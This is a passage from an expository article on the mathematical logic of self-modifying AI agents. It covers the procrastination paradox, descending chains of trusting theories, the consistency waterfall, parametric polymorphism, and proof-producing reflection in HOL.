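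No program could decide exactly as these agents do, because it would have to search through infinitely many proofs before it could conclude that none of them proves B(m+1). But the result is the same for agents with a suggester and a verifier. The suggester of agent n supplies the five-line proof together with the calculation that n does not code a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1. The verifier accepts the proof, and the agent waits. A calculation that always finishes determines whether such an agent presses, so "some agent from k on presses" is now a Σ1 statement. The statement is still false, and the theories still prove it. This is the simplest kind of falsehood that a consistent theory of this strength can prove. Such a theory cannot prove a false Π1 statement, because it would also prove the counterexample and so be inconsistent.

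### An agent with a non-standard number

T(0) proves that some agent presses. For each particular number m, it also proves that agent m waits, because a proof can trace that agent's program to the end. Logicians call a theory ω-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property and also proves, separately for each ordinary number 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number lacks it. T(0) is ω-inconsistent, as is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". Both can still be consistent because no finite proof uses all the separate results, and T(0) never proves the general statement that every agent waits.

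Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent theory has a model, which is a mathematical structure in which all its axioms hold. In a model of T(0), some agent presses, but its number cannot be 0, 1, 2 or any other number we could reach by counting. The model must therefore also contain non-standard numbers, which are larger than all the ordinary ones but still obey the axioms of PA.

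The consistency proof suggests what such a model can look like. If ZFC is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", for the same reason PA does. The enlarged theory has a model, and the natural numbers of that model include a smallest N that codes a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1. No ordinary number codes such a proof, so N is non-standard. The chain ends in this model because T(N) is just PA. The suggester of agent N cannot supply a valid proof, since its calculation about N has the opposite result in this model, so agent N presses the button and all the agents before it were right to wait.

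The theories thus correctly describe a situation in which the chain has a last member, as the sequence from T7 down to ZFC does. But no such N exists among the ordinary numbers, so the agents wait for a successor that doesn't exist.

### An induction with no base case

The five-line proof shows that if T(n+1) is right about the later agents, then so is T(n). This is like the step of a mathematical induction, but there is no base case. Similarly, if there is a last number somewhere after n+1, then there is a last number somewhere after n. Every step of this kind is correct, even though there is no last number.

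The finite sequence of theories does have a base case, namely the agent that uses plain ZFC and presses the button. A deadline for pressing it would also provide one. In general, if the chain of successors must end after finitely many steps, whatever the agents decide, the last agent cannot pass the task on.

Albert Visser (1988) studied chains of this kind 25 years before the workshop, in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*. An ascending sequence of theories starts from one that we accept and adds statements of trust step by step. Descending sequences, Visser wrote, "rest on presumption", because each theory contains the claim that the next one is reliable. He called such theories "thoroughly ungrounded" and wrote the paper as a case study of this ungroundedness. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, reconstruct Visser's chain using a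 condition much like Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, that no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). They note that the theories in this chain are consistent but not 1-consistent, which means that they prove false Σ1 statements.

Without a base case, nothing guarantees that the theorems are true, but its absence alone does not make them false. A chain in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent also lacks a base case, and its theories can all be sound. Stiennon's theorem shows that a definition does not always need a base case either. So whether the chain proves a falsehood also depends on which statements each theory accepts because the next one proves them.

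### Yablo's paradox

In *Waterfall Truth Predicates*, Demski found an argument closely related to the button argument, but with truth in place of proof. Alfred Tarski had shown that a language such as that of arithmetic cannot contain its own truth predicate, a formula that holds of exactly the true statements of the language. The usual remedy is a numbered series of predicates, each of which applies only to statements that use lower-numbered ones. Demski reversed the order, so that each predicate applies only to statements that use higher-numbered ones. Without a further condition, this would probably reproduce the simple, inconsistent chain of theories, so Demski added the same kind of condition as before.

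To test the result, Demski used a paradox by the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Imagine an endless list of sentences, each of which reads "all the sentences after this one are false". Suppose one of them is true. Then all the later ones are false, including the next one. But every sentence after that one is also false, which makes that one true. This is a contradiction, so no sentence on the list can be true. But if they are all false, every sentence is followed only by false ones, which makes it true.

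Demski's theory proves, one at a time, that the sentences are false. From outside, we can see that this would make all of them true, so the theory is unsound. If the theory could prove that general conclusion itself, it would be inconsistent. A reply to the post proposes a slightly different condition, that no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZFC, and adapts Hilton's proof to argue that the theory is consistent. The reply leaves open how to define "uses only higher predicates" for statements that refer to all the later predicates at once, as Yablo's sentences do.

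If each agent pressed the button exactly when no later agent did, their rule would have the same structure as Yablo's list, with "presses" in place of "true", and the agents could not all follow it. The agents in the chain instead press when they have no proof that a later agent will. They can all follow this rule by waiting, but then what they have each proved, that a later agent will press, is false. Replacing truth with provability in the same way turns Curry's paradox into Löb's theorem. In Yablo's case, it turns a contradiction into an endless series of false theorems.

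### How much trust a chain can carry

The trust schema covers statements of every kind, but line 3 of the button argument uses it only for B(n+2). In full, B(k) is the statement "for some m ≥ k, no number codes a T(m)-proof of B(m+1)". This is a Σ2 statement, so the argument applies even to a chain in which each theory trusts the next only about Σ2 statements.

That limit agrees with a theorem of Pakhomov and Walsh, which Łełyk and Walsh cite in terms of 2-consistency. A Π2 statement has the form "for every n there is an m for which a checkable property holds", and a theory is 2-consistent if it is consistent with every true Π2 statement. By the theorem, no program can list an endless chain of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next one 2-consistent.

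A theory is 2-consistent exactly when it is sound for Σ2 statements, meaning that every Σ2 statement it proves is true. This is because a theory contradicts a true Π2 statement exactly when it proves that statement's negation, and the negations of true Π2 statements are the false Σ2 statements. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) therefore describes the theorem as a result about soundness for Σ2 statements.

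The button argument amounts to a short proof of Łełyk and Walsh's theorem, though they do not discuss agents. The same five lines apply to any chain that a program can list and in which each theory proves the next one sound for Σ2 statements. T(n) therefore proves B(n+1) for every n. Since nobody presses the button, every theory in the chain proves a false Σ2 statement, and none of them is 2-consistent.

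Pakhomov and Walsh give a different argument, using Gödel's second theorem. Let D be the statement that a forbidden chain exists, and suppose D is true. Remove the first theory, T(0), from the chain. "Each remaining theory proves the next one 2-consistent" is a true Π2 statement, so T(0) stays consistent when we add it as an axiom. Since T(0) also proves that T(1) is 2-consistent, T(0) with the added axiom proves D, with the shortened chain as the example. So D is consistent with basic arithmetic. This argument assumed only D and basic arithmetic, so the two together prove their own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, they are therefore inconsistent, which means D is false.

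Both proofs depend on the chain looking the same after we remove its first member, just as each agent in the paradox faces the same situation as the one before. The button argument has the advantage of producing a particular false theorem for each theory.

### Chains that are harder to describe

The theorem applies to chains that a program can list. Montalbán and Shavrukov independently asked whether a chain of 2-consistent theories could exist if listing it required something more powerful than an ordinary program, such as a program that can look up whether any given program halts. Łełyk and Walsh show that the answer depends on how a formula of arithmetic describes the chain.

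One way to define the chain is with a formula that separates the axioms of T(n) from other statements. A suitable chain exists with a Π1 or Σ2 formula, but not with a Σ1 formula. Another way is with a formula that picks out, for each n, a program that lists the axioms of T(n). If each theory uses this formula to identify the next, a suitable chain exists with a Π2 formula but not with a Σ2 formula. Corresponding results hold for the levels above 2-consistency.

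These chains do not seem to help an agent. In the version with a Σ2 sorting formula, each T(n) has just one axiom beyond the base theory, and a computer could easily write all these axioms down. T(n) proves that whatever theory fits the complicated description is 2-consistent. But to approve its successor, the agent would also have to prove that the axioms in the successor's verifier are the ones that fit the description. If every theory in the chain could prove this about the next, a program could list a chain of the kind Pakhomov and Walsh ruled out.

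Even an indescribable chain is impossible under a much stronger notion of soundness. A Π¹₁ statement makes a claim about all sets of numbers, whereas the statements considered so far are only about numbers. A theory is Π¹₁-sound if every Π¹₁ statement it proves is true. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that there is no infinite chain of Π¹₁-sound theories in which each theory proves the next one Π¹₁-sound, whether or not anything can list the chain. Walsh (2021), in *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis*, extends the result to theories whose axioms no program can list, although the theories must include somewhat stronger axioms. The 2021 proof uses no self-referring sentence, so at this level, at least, the impossibility of endless trust does not depend on self-reference.

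### Trust in Σ1 statements only

A chain can exist if each theory proves a slightly weaker claim about the next. Pakhomov and Walsh construct one that a program can list, in which every theory is 1-consistent and proves that the next one is. A theory is 1-consistent if all the Σ1 statements it proves are true.

Pakhomov and Walsh's theories contain a false axiom, which states that IΣ2, a part of PA with restricted induction, proves a false Σ1 statement through a proof with some code number p. For the nth theory, the axiom adds that one can start from a weak arithmetic, add trust in Σ1 statements p−n times, and still have a theory that is sound for such statements. Each theory uses up one of these rounds of trust when it proves the next one reliable. Because IΣ2 is sound, p must be non-standard, so p−n never reaches zero at any point in the chain. The false part of the axiom is a Σ2 statement,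 which they chose so that it leads to no false Σ1 theorems.

For agents whose decisions always finish, "some later agent presses" is a Σ1 statement, so this chain should be enough for the button goal. Suppose agent m searches the T(m)-proofs up to some length it can compute in advance. It waits if it finds a proof that a later agent will press, and otherwise it presses. T(n) can verify the full run of agent n+1's program. If agent n+1 presses, T(n) proves that an agent after n presses. If agent n+1 waits, it has found a T(n+1)-proof that a later agent will press. That is a Σ1 statement, and T(n) proves that any Σ1 statement provable in T(n+1) is true. So for every n, T(n) proves that an agent after n will press. This time the theorem is true, because T(n) proves no false Σ1 statements.

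The button does get pressed, but only because some agent fails to find a proof that it may wait. Such a proof exists at every step, but some of these proofs will exceed any length limit the agents compute in advance. To show that the next theory is reliable, T(n) must prove that p is not one of the numbers from 0 to n. The direct way is to verify every Σ1 statement that IΣ2 proves with a code up to n, and the searches this requires soon become astronomically long. An agent that can no longer complete them presses the button, but it may also reject a harmless rewrite for the same reason.

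## Trusting a successor only on claims that nothing bad will happen

In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain, each theory trusts the next on every statement, and the chain never ends. Together, these two properties let the theories prove falsehoods. The problem can be repaired either by giving up the endless chain or by having each theory trust its successor on fewer statements.

### A ladder that ends

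The sequence from T7 down to ZFC, in which each theory trusts the one below it, is a repair of the first kind and allows seven rewrites.

If a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, then all these theories are consistent. Its existence implies that there is a set in which all the axioms of ZFC hold and whose natural numbers are the ordinary ones. Everything ZFC proves holds in this set, so the trust schema for ZFC holds there too, and therefore so do all the axioms of T1. Everything T1 proves then also holds in the set, and the same argument applies to T2, T3 and every later theory.

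Starting with a stronger theory delays the last rewrite but doesn't prevent it. Let Tω combine the axioms of T0, T1, T2 and so on. An agent that uses Tω can approve a successor that uses any of these theories, so it can choose at its first rewrite how many more may follow. Pakhomov and Walsh define iterations of trust that go further still. Logicians number the levels with ordinals, which continue after all the counting numbers with ω, ω+1, and so on. But each rewrite moves to a lower level, and every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite, so an agent that starts at any of these levels can make only finitely many rewrites.

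### A chain that passes on only consistency

At the December 2013 workshop, Benja Fallenstein and the computer scientist Paul Christiano found a repair of the second kind. In their chain, which Fallenstein wrote up, T(n) consists of PA and one further axiom:

if n does not code a ZFC-proof of 0 = 1, then T(n+1) is consistent.

The condition is the same as in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's chain, but it now introduces one consistency statement instead of a trust schema for all statements. The diagonal lemma again lets us define theories that each refer to the next.

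As in that chain, PA can check the condition for any particular n. So if ZFC is consistent, T(n) proves that T(n+1) is consistent.

PA cannot prove this for all n at once. The obvious proof would again need the consistency of ZFC, and a short argument from Löb's theorem rules out any other proof. Suppose PA did prove that every T(n) proves T(n+1) consistent, and let Z be the statement "every theory in the chain is inconsistent".

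1. If PA proves Z, then each T(n) proves that T(n+1) is inconsistent, because T(n) includes PA.
2. By the supposition, T(n) also proves that T(n+1) is consistent. So every T(n) is inconsistent, which is what Z states.
3. PA can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves "if PA proves Z, then Z". By Löb's theorem, PA proves Z.

PA is sound, so every theory in the chain would in fact be inconsistent. The axiom needs its condition because, without it, PA could easily prove that every theory in the chain has an axiom stating that the next is consistent, and by the same argument they would all be inconsistent.

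### Why these theories prove only truths

Hilton's proof that the older chain is consistent works here with one change. If the condition first failed at some number N, T(N) would still have the same theorems as PA, but each theory T(n) from T(N−1) to T(0) would add only the statement that T(n+1) is consistent. ZFC proves that these theories are consistent too.

So if ZFC is consistent, T(0) is too. The later theories are then consistent by induction. T(n) already proves that T(n+1) is consistent, so if T(n+1) were inconsistent, T(n) would also prove that and would itself be inconsistent.

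Fallenstein adds that the condition doesn't have to mention ZFC and can instead read "if n does not code a T(0)-proof of 0 = 1". Let P(0) be PA, and let each P(k+1) be P(k) plus the statement that P(k) is consistent. If T(0) were inconsistent, the chain would end at PA when it reached the smallest number N that codes such a proof, and T(0) would have the same theorems as P(N). P(N) would then be inconsistent too. So anyone who believes that every P(k) is consistent must also believe that the theories in the chain are consistent. This version also works with ZFC as the base instead of PA, which suits agents whose expected utilities are defined in set theory.

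T(n) is also sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Its only axiom beyond PA states that T(n+1) is consistent if a certain condition holds, and this axiom is true because T(n+1) is consistent.

In the older chain, the axioms of T(n) were true only if T(n+1) was sound, which required T(n+2) to be sound, and so on without end. Here the axiom of T(n) requires only that T(n+1) be consistent, which has a separate proof.

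Logicians already knew that such chains exist. Łełyk and Walsh report that Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay had answered a question from Haim Gaifman by finding an endless sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. The workshop's contribution was to use such chains in agents that approve successors.

### What consistency is worth

An agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust that theory on every Π1 statement. Let φ be the statement "for every x, P(x)", where P is a checkable property. T(n) can reason as follows:

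1. Suppose T(n+1) proves φ, but φ is false. Then P fails for some number x.
2. A calculation that always finishes shows that P fails for x. PA can carry out this calculation, so PA proves that φ is false.
3. T(n+1) includes PA, so it proves this too. It then proves both φ and the negation of φ.
4. But T(n+1) is consistent. So if T(n+1) proves φ, then φ is true.

Conversely, anyone who trusts T(n+1) on Π1 statements must believe that it is consistent. The statement 0 = 1 counts as Π1, and because it is false, trusting T(n+1) on it means believing that T(n+1) does not prove it. Pakhomov and Walsh recall that even a weak arithmetic proves that consistency and trust in Π1 statements are equivalent.

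For Σ1 statements the argument fails at step 2. If "for some x, P(x)" is false, then P fails for every x, and no single calculation shows that. For example, PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent but proves a false Σ1 statement.

### Sorting goals by their form

Consider an agent with the goal G that the AI never destroys the world. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's design, an agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to its goal. Agent n, which uses T(n), wants to leave a successor in charge that uses T(n+1), and T(n) can argue like this:

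1. By the successor's code, it takes an action b only if T(n+1) proves "if the successor does b, then G".
2. G is Π1, and whether the successor does b is checkable, so the whole conditional is Π1. T(n) trusts T(n+1) on it, so it is true.
3. The successor does b. So G is true.

The successor also needs a harmless fallback for when it cannot prove anything useful. Agent n can then approve agent n+1, which can approve agent n+2 in the same way, and so on indefinitely.

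G is Π1 only if "the AI has not destroyed the world by time t" is checkable for each t. According to Fallenstein, it is checkable if the world is computable and only a limited amount of computation can happen in it before any given time.

The form of the goal matters because only some failures happen at a definite time. If the world ends, a long enough calculation would show when, contradicting the successor's proof that it never happens. There is no such moment of failure when a button is simply never pressed. For the same reason, postponement doesn't violate a safety goal, and an endless line of agents that only hand over control will never destroy the world. Computer scientists similarly distinguish "safety" properties of a program (nothing bad happens) from "liveness" properties (something good eventually happens), terms that go back to Leslie Lamport in the 1970s.

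The button goal, by contrast, requires that something happen. To justify waiting by the general argument, agent n needs the axiom "if T(n+1) proves that a later agent will press, then a later agent will press". For agents whose decisions always finish, "a later agent will press" is a Σ1 statement. The axiom is true, because T(n+1) is sound, but the trust that T(n) gets from consistency does not cover it. Agent n therefore cannot use this argument to justify waiting, and if it has no other proof, it presses the button by default.

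A clever suggester might still find a different proof, for example by tracing the next agent's program until that agent presses. The resulting delay is harmless. Suppose waiting is worth 1 only if a later agent really presses. If every agent waited, agent 0 would have a T(0)-proof that a later agent presses. Since T(0) is sound, a later agent would press, which contradicts the assumption that every agent waited. So these agents press the button after finitely many steps, whatever their suggesters propose.

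*Vingean Reflection* lists this chain, under the name "consistency waterfall", among the solutions to both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. The chain does solve both, but for different goals. It overcomes the Löbian obstacle when the goal is never to destroy the world, since agents can then keep approving successors forever. It avoids the procrastination paradox when the goal is to press the button, since the button does get pressed, but an agent with that goal still has no general argument for approving a successor.

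With a deadline, the goal becomes a claim on which an agent can trust its successor. "Some agent presses the button by step 100" can be checked by running the first hundred or so steps. A checkable statement counts as Π1, because putting an unused "for every n" in front of it doesn't change its meaning. Agents 0 to 99 can therefore all wait and trust the next agent to ensure that the goal is met. Agent 100 cannot, because a press at step 101 would be too late. T(100) is sound, so it does not prove that waiting would meet the goal, and agent 100 presses.

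Limiting the goal to the first hundred steps also helps the agent that must choose between a poor substitute today and the real button tomorrow. The agent can then hand control to a successor whose fallback is to press the real button. The successor will do something else only if T(n+1) proves that the alternative is at least as good, and the agent, reasoning in T(n), can trust that proof.

Small changes of wording can move a goal across the line:

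| Goal | Form | Does the chain's Π1 trust cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI never destroys the world | Π1 | Yes |
| Some agent presses the button by step 100 | Checkable | Yes |
| The fire brigade puts out every fire within a day | Π1 | Yes |
| Some agent presses the button one day | Σ1 | No |
| The fire brigade puts out every fire sooner or later | Π2 | No |
| From some day on, no fire breaks out | Σ2 | No |

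Joining several Π1 goals with "and" makes another Π1 goal, so an agent can have both a list of deadlines and a ban on destroying the world. The ban alone would be a poor goal, because an agent that does nothing may satisfy it.

### Comparing discounted rewards

Most things people want from an agent come in degrees, which neither a ban nor a list of deadlines expresses well. Fallenstein and Soares show that the chain can also handle one common way of adding up rewards over an unlimited future.

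Let u(a, t) be the expected reward at future step t if the agent takes action a now, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each step has a weight γ(t), called a discount factor, and the weights add up to a finite total c. The value of action a is

V(a) = γ(0)·u(a, 0) + γ(1)·u(a, 1) + γ(2)·u(a, 2) + …

The agent needs a proof that V(a) ≥ V(f), where f is its fallback. If this inequality is false, a finite calculation can refute it, even though both values are infinite sums. The rewards are bounded, so after finitely many steps one can calculate upper and lower bounds on the value of each action.

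- best(a, M) is the sum for action a up to step M, plus the full weight of every later step. It is the value a would have if every reward after step M were 1.
- worst(f, N) is the sum for the fallback up to step N and nothing more. It is the value f would have if every reward after step N were 0.

Fallenstein and Soares replace V(a) ≥ V(f) with the statement

for all M and N, best(a, M) ≥ worst(f, N).

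The two are equivalent. If V(a) ≥ V(f), then best(a, M) ≥ V(a) ≥ V(f) ≥ worst(f, N) for every M and N. Conversely, if best(a, M) ≥ worst(f, N) for every M and N, then V(a) ≥ V(f), because best(a, M) approaches V(a) as M grows and worst(f, N) approaches V(f) as N grows.

A program can check each case of the new statement if the rewards, the weights and the total c are fractions it can compute. The sum of the weights after step M has infinitely many terms, but the program can compute it as c minus the sum of the weights up to M. So the statement is Π1, and T(n) can trust T(n+1) on it.

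Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The fallback earns a reward of 1 at step 0 and nothing afterwards, so its value is 1/2. Action a earns nothing at step 0 and 1 at every later step, so its value is also 1/2, and it passes. Now suppose action a misses its reward at step 3, which has weight 1/16. After step 3, a has earned 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and the remaining steps can add at most 1/16. Its value is therefore at most 7/16, which is less than 1/2, so four steps are enough to refute the claim that a is at least as good as the fallback.

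Nothing like this works for the button goal, because a press is worth 1 however late it comes. After a million steps without a press, the best possible outcome is still 1. With discounting, the most that the future can still add shrinks towards zero, but this changes the agent's goal by making a later press worth less.

The claim that V(a) is strictly greater than V(f) is Σ1, because a sufficiently precise calculation can prove it if it is true, but no calculation can refute it if the two values are equal. A Gödel machine that accepts only strict improvements would therefore need trust in Σ1 claims, which this chain does not provide. It could instead require V(a) to exceed V(f) by at least some fixed amount, such as 1/1000, which is again a Π1 claim.

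Fallenstein and Soares state that their proof for approving successors has a counterpart for discounted rewards, but omit the details. The requirement that a program can compute the expected rewards excludes agents such as AIXI. AIXI averages over every environment that a program could produce, and no program can compute that average exactly.

### What the chain costs

Each theory in the chain is strictly weaker than the one before. The extra axiom of T(n+1) is a Π1 statement that T(n+1) proves, so T(n) proves it too. T(n) therefore proves everything that T(n+1) proves. It also proves that T(n+1) is consistent, which T(n+1) cannot prove.

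Any proof the successor actually finds has a counterpart in the agent's own theory, even if it proves a Σ1 statement, which the trust does not cover. The agent could therefore accept each of the successor's conclusions on seeing the proof. But it cannot promise in advance to accept them all, which approving a successor requires.

The agents also cannot regain their lost strength by eventually returning to an earlier theory. Łełyk and Walsh point out that consistent theories cannot form a finite loop in which each proves the next one consistent. If two theories S and S′ each proved the other consistent, S would trust S′ on Π1 statements, including the statement that S is consistent. S could then verify S′'s proof of that statement and so prove its own consistency.

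Fallenstein argues that the loss is limited, based on a standard measure of a theory's strength called the proof-theoretic ordinal. Roughly, it measures how long an ordering can be while the theory can still prove that the ordering has no infinite descending sequence. Pakhomov and Walsh define it as the smallest ordinal at least as long as every ordering of a simple computable kind for which the theory proves this. For PA it is ε0, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and so on.

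This ordinal never increases along the chain, because each theory proves everything the next one proves. It also can't decrease infinitely often, because no infinite sequence of ordinals is strictly decreasing. So all the theories from T(n0) on, for some n0, have the same ordinal, and an agent that starts with T(n0) can approve any number of successors without loss by this measure. Fallenstein guessed that the ordinal is ε0 from the start of the chain but had not had time to check.

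Under Pakhomov and Walsh's definition, the guess is right, because adding a true Π1 statement to PA never changes the ordinal. Suppose a theory needs such a statement to prove that an ordering has no endless descent. We can redefine the ordering so that it stops at the first counterexample to the statement. Since the statement is true, there is no counterexample, and the ordering stays the same length. The theory can now prove that the ordering has no endless descent without the extra statement, because either the statement is true and the old proof works, or the ordering is finite.

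This makes the equal ordinals less reassuring than they first appear. The theories in the chain differ only in which true Π1 statements they prove, and those statements don't affect the ordinal. But an agent with a safety goal has to prove statements of this kind, so a later agent may fail to find a proof that some action is safe even though an earlier agent could have found one. Every theory in the chain includes PA, however, so every successor can still prove whatever PA can prove about an action's safety.

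The restriction to Π1 statements is a more serious limitation for agents with open-ended goals. Someone who wants a disease cured, no matter when, has to give the agent a deadline or a discount rate, and either one changes the goal. Pakhomov and Walsh showed that some chains trust Σ1 statements, but this one does not.

The agent must also move to a new theory at every step, even when it has no other reason to change its code. T(n) does not prove its own consistency, so an agent that uses T(n) cannot use this argument to approve an exact copy of itself, even for the goal of never destroying the world.

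## Proofs that hold at every strength of the theory, and their test in a proof assistant

An agent can leave its code unchanged only if it can keep using the same theory. That theory cannot contain the full trust schema for itself, but in 2012 Benja Fallenstein found a way to get close. *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*, Fallenstein's post on the forum LessWrong, takes up a question from a talk by Yudkowsky about how an AI could completely rewrite itself over and over without losing a little trust in mathematics each time.

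Fallenstein's answer is a theory that mentions a number, κ (kappa), which measures how much trust is left. The theory does not fix κ, and the agent acts only on proofs that work for every value of κ. The method became known as parametric polymorphism, after the programmers' term for code that works on data of any type.

### One theory with an unspecified number

Call the theory Tκ. It has the axioms of PA, in a language with the extra symbol κ for some natural number, and a weakened trust schema. For every statement φ(κ), whether or not it actually mentions κ, the schema contains the axiom

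if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

The axiom refers to proofs in Tκ itself, which the diagonal lemma allows. Suppose Tκ proves "the bridge holds for κ days". The full trust schema would let an agent infer that the bridge holds for κ days. The weakened schema lets it infer only that the bridge holds for κ − 1 days, or nothing if κ is 0.

Löb's theorem does not make Tκ inconsistent, because all its theorems are true for every value of κ. The proof is an induction on that value:

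1. If κ is 0, the weakened schema makes no claim. Only the axioms of PA are left, and they are true.
2. Suppose the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything Tκ proves is also true when κ is n. So if Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true. This is exactly what the schema claims when κ is n + 1, so the axioms are true for that value too.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's endless chain has a counterpart to the second step but lacks a base case, which κ = 0 provides here.

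A Tκ-proof of φ(κ) therefore guarantees φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. We can see this from outside, but Tκ cannot prove it about its own proofs, because it would then have the full trust schema. Tκ also cannot prove that κ > 0. If we replace φ with 0 = 1, Tκ's own schema becomes "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". A proof of κ > 0 would give Tκ a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

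### How an agent approves an exact copy of itself

Take an agent whose goal is that nothing bad ever happens. At step t, it takes an action a only if it has a Tκ-proof of this statement:

if the agent takes action a at step t, then nothing bad happens from step t to step t + κ.

Without such a proof, it takes a fallback that Tκ proves to be harmless forever. Suppose that action a is a small job that leaves the agent's code unchanged, so that the successor applies the same rule with the same theory. Tκ can prove each of these lines:

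1. Nothing bad happens at step t itself. This is an ordinary fact about the job. If κ is 0, the agent needs nothing more.
2. If κ > 0, the successor's choice at step t + 1 matters too. By its code, the successor takes either the harmless fallback or an action b for which Tκ proves "if the agent takes b at step t + 1, then nothing bad happens from step t + 1 to step t + 1 + κ".
3. The weakened schema puts κ − 1 in place of κ. So if the successor takes b, then nothing bad happens from step t + 1 to step t + κ. **This line uses the trust.**
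4. So in every case, nothing bad happens from step t to step t + κ.

The schema shortens the successor's guarantee by one step. That guarantee also starts one step later than the agent's own, so it ends exactly where the agent needs it to. The successor can approve its own successor by the same argument, and so on without end, with the same code and theory throughout.

κ does not act as a deadline. Whatever Tκ proves about κ is true of every number, so an action that passes the test is safe for any number of steps.

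The weakened schema applies to statements of every form, so it covers some goals that the consistency chain does not. One is the Π2 goal that every program the agents start will eventually halt. At step t, the agent has to show that every program started between step t and step t + κ halts. If κ is 0, these are only the programs it starts itself, and the successor's proofs cover the later ones. The fire brigade's goal of eventually putting out every fire works the same way, as long as the crew sent out on the day of a fire is sure to put it out. If that crew may leave the fire to a later one, the agent has no basis for its proof when κ is 0.

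### Where the proof of waiting fails

Suppose that the agents in the button argument use Tκ, that they press the button by default, and that waiting is worth 1 only if a later agent really presses. The first three lines of the six-line proof still go through. Line 4 now has a condition: if κ > 0 and Tκ proves that the successor's action is at least as good as pressing, then it is. The conclusion has the same condition:

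if κ > 0, then waiting is at least as good as pressing.

The verifier requires this conclusion without the condition. To remove the condition, the agent would have to prove either that κ > 0, which Tκ cannot prove, or that waiting is harmless even if κ is 0. The second proof also fails, because the successor's proofs guarantee nothing when κ is 0. The agent therefore presses the button.

As with ZFC, a cleverer suggester cannot find another proof, because then all the agents would wait and Tκ would have proved a falsehood.

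The agent also cannot leave the task to a successor. Stating the goal as "someone presses the button by step t + κ" does not help, because when κ is 0 somebody has to press at step t. A deadline helps, as it does with the consistency chain. If the deadline is step 100, an agent at step 50 can wait, because it can prove that nobody will have missed the deadline by step 50 + κ.

An agent could also assume that κ is greater than some number n. In *Relating Modal Polymorphism to PA with soundness*, IAFF-User-169 (2015) planned to work out how a theory with this assumption handles the procrastination paradox. For Tκ, the answer follows from the schema. Suppose Tκ proves "if κ > n − 1, then φ", where φ does not mention κ. By the schema, if κ > 0 and κ − 1 > n − 1, then φ is true. So an agent that assumes κ > n can trust a successor that assumes κ > n − 1. After at most n + 1 delays, the decision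 reaches an agent that assumes nothing about κ, and this agent presses the button. With the extra assumption, the method again uses a finite descending sequence of theories, like the one from T7 down to ZFC.

### A loss of strength as an event approaches

MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists Fallenstein's note "Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism". Such a loss of mathematical strength can arise in the theory Tκ because how much an agent can prove about an event depends on how far ahead the event is.

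Suppose opening a valve is safe if and only if Tκ is consistent. At step 4, an agent considers setting a timer that will open the valve at step 5. If κ is 0, the agent only has to show that nothing bad happens at step 4, when the valve is still shut. If κ is greater than 0, the schema implies that Tκ is consistent, so opening the valve is safe. The agent therefore sets the timer.

Suppose the agent leaves the decision to step 5 and then considers opening the valve by hand. If κ is 0, it has to show that nothing bad happens at step 5, when the valve opens. But the schema does not imply that Tκ is consistent when κ is 0. The agent's successor therefore cannot justify carrying out the plan, even though the agent could justify it a step in advance, and the valve stays shut.

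In general, an agent can use k layers of trust to judge an event k steps ahead, and it has fewer layers as the event approaches. Unlike in the consistency chain, this loss does not build up from one agent to the next, so the thousandth agent can judge an event ten steps ahead as well as the first agent could.

### Large cardinals in place of κ

A later version of the idea, model polymorphism, replaces κ with a supply of strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are the sizes of uncountable sets too large to build up from smaller ones. Taking all the subsets of a smaller set gives a collection that is still smaller, and so does taking the union of smaller sets, provided the number of sets in the union is also smaller.

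A set this large can contain a model of an agent's logic, which gives the agent a reason to trust proofs in that logic. Whatever the logic proves is true in the model, so if φ means the same inside the model as outside, a proof of φ shows that φ is true.

In 2015, Fallenstein and Kumar put this into practice in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*. Ramana Kumar was then a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge. HOL is higher-order logic, which can make general statements about functions and sets as well as about single objects. HOL4 is a proof assistant for this logic, a program that checks every step of the formal proofs people write in it.

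The motivating example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If the part that handles updates could never change, one proof that this part works would be enough. The problem is harder if an update can also change how the system handles later updates.

Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, together with any updates it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Let LCA(t), for "large-cardinal assumption", mean roughly that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. LCA(0) requires only a collection big enough to contain HOL's basic infinite set. LCA(t + 1) requires a strongly inaccessible collection with a smaller part for which LCA(t) holds. The system installs version v only if it receives a HOL proof of the statement

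for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v).

Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection principle lets one draw a conclusion from the existence of such a proof:

if HOL proves "for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v)", then for every t, if LCA(t + 1), then Safe(t, v).

The principle requires one more cardinal outside the proof than inside it. Gödel's second theorem makes some difference of this kind unavoidable. But the system can afford the extra cardinal, because installing an update leaves one update fewer to worry about. The argument for the first version, v0, goes as follows:

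1. Ordinary verification shows that v0 behaves safely until its first update, so Safe(0, v0) is true.
2. To show Safe(t + 1, v0), it is enough to show Safe(t, v) for every version v that v0 would install.
3. v0 installs v only with a HOL proof of the required statement. If LCA(t + 1) holds, the reflection principle then gives Safe(t, v).
4. So for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v0).

The last line is the statement the system requires of its updates, so v0 would pass its own test. An update with the same rule can pass by the same argument, because HOL can prove the reflection principle too.

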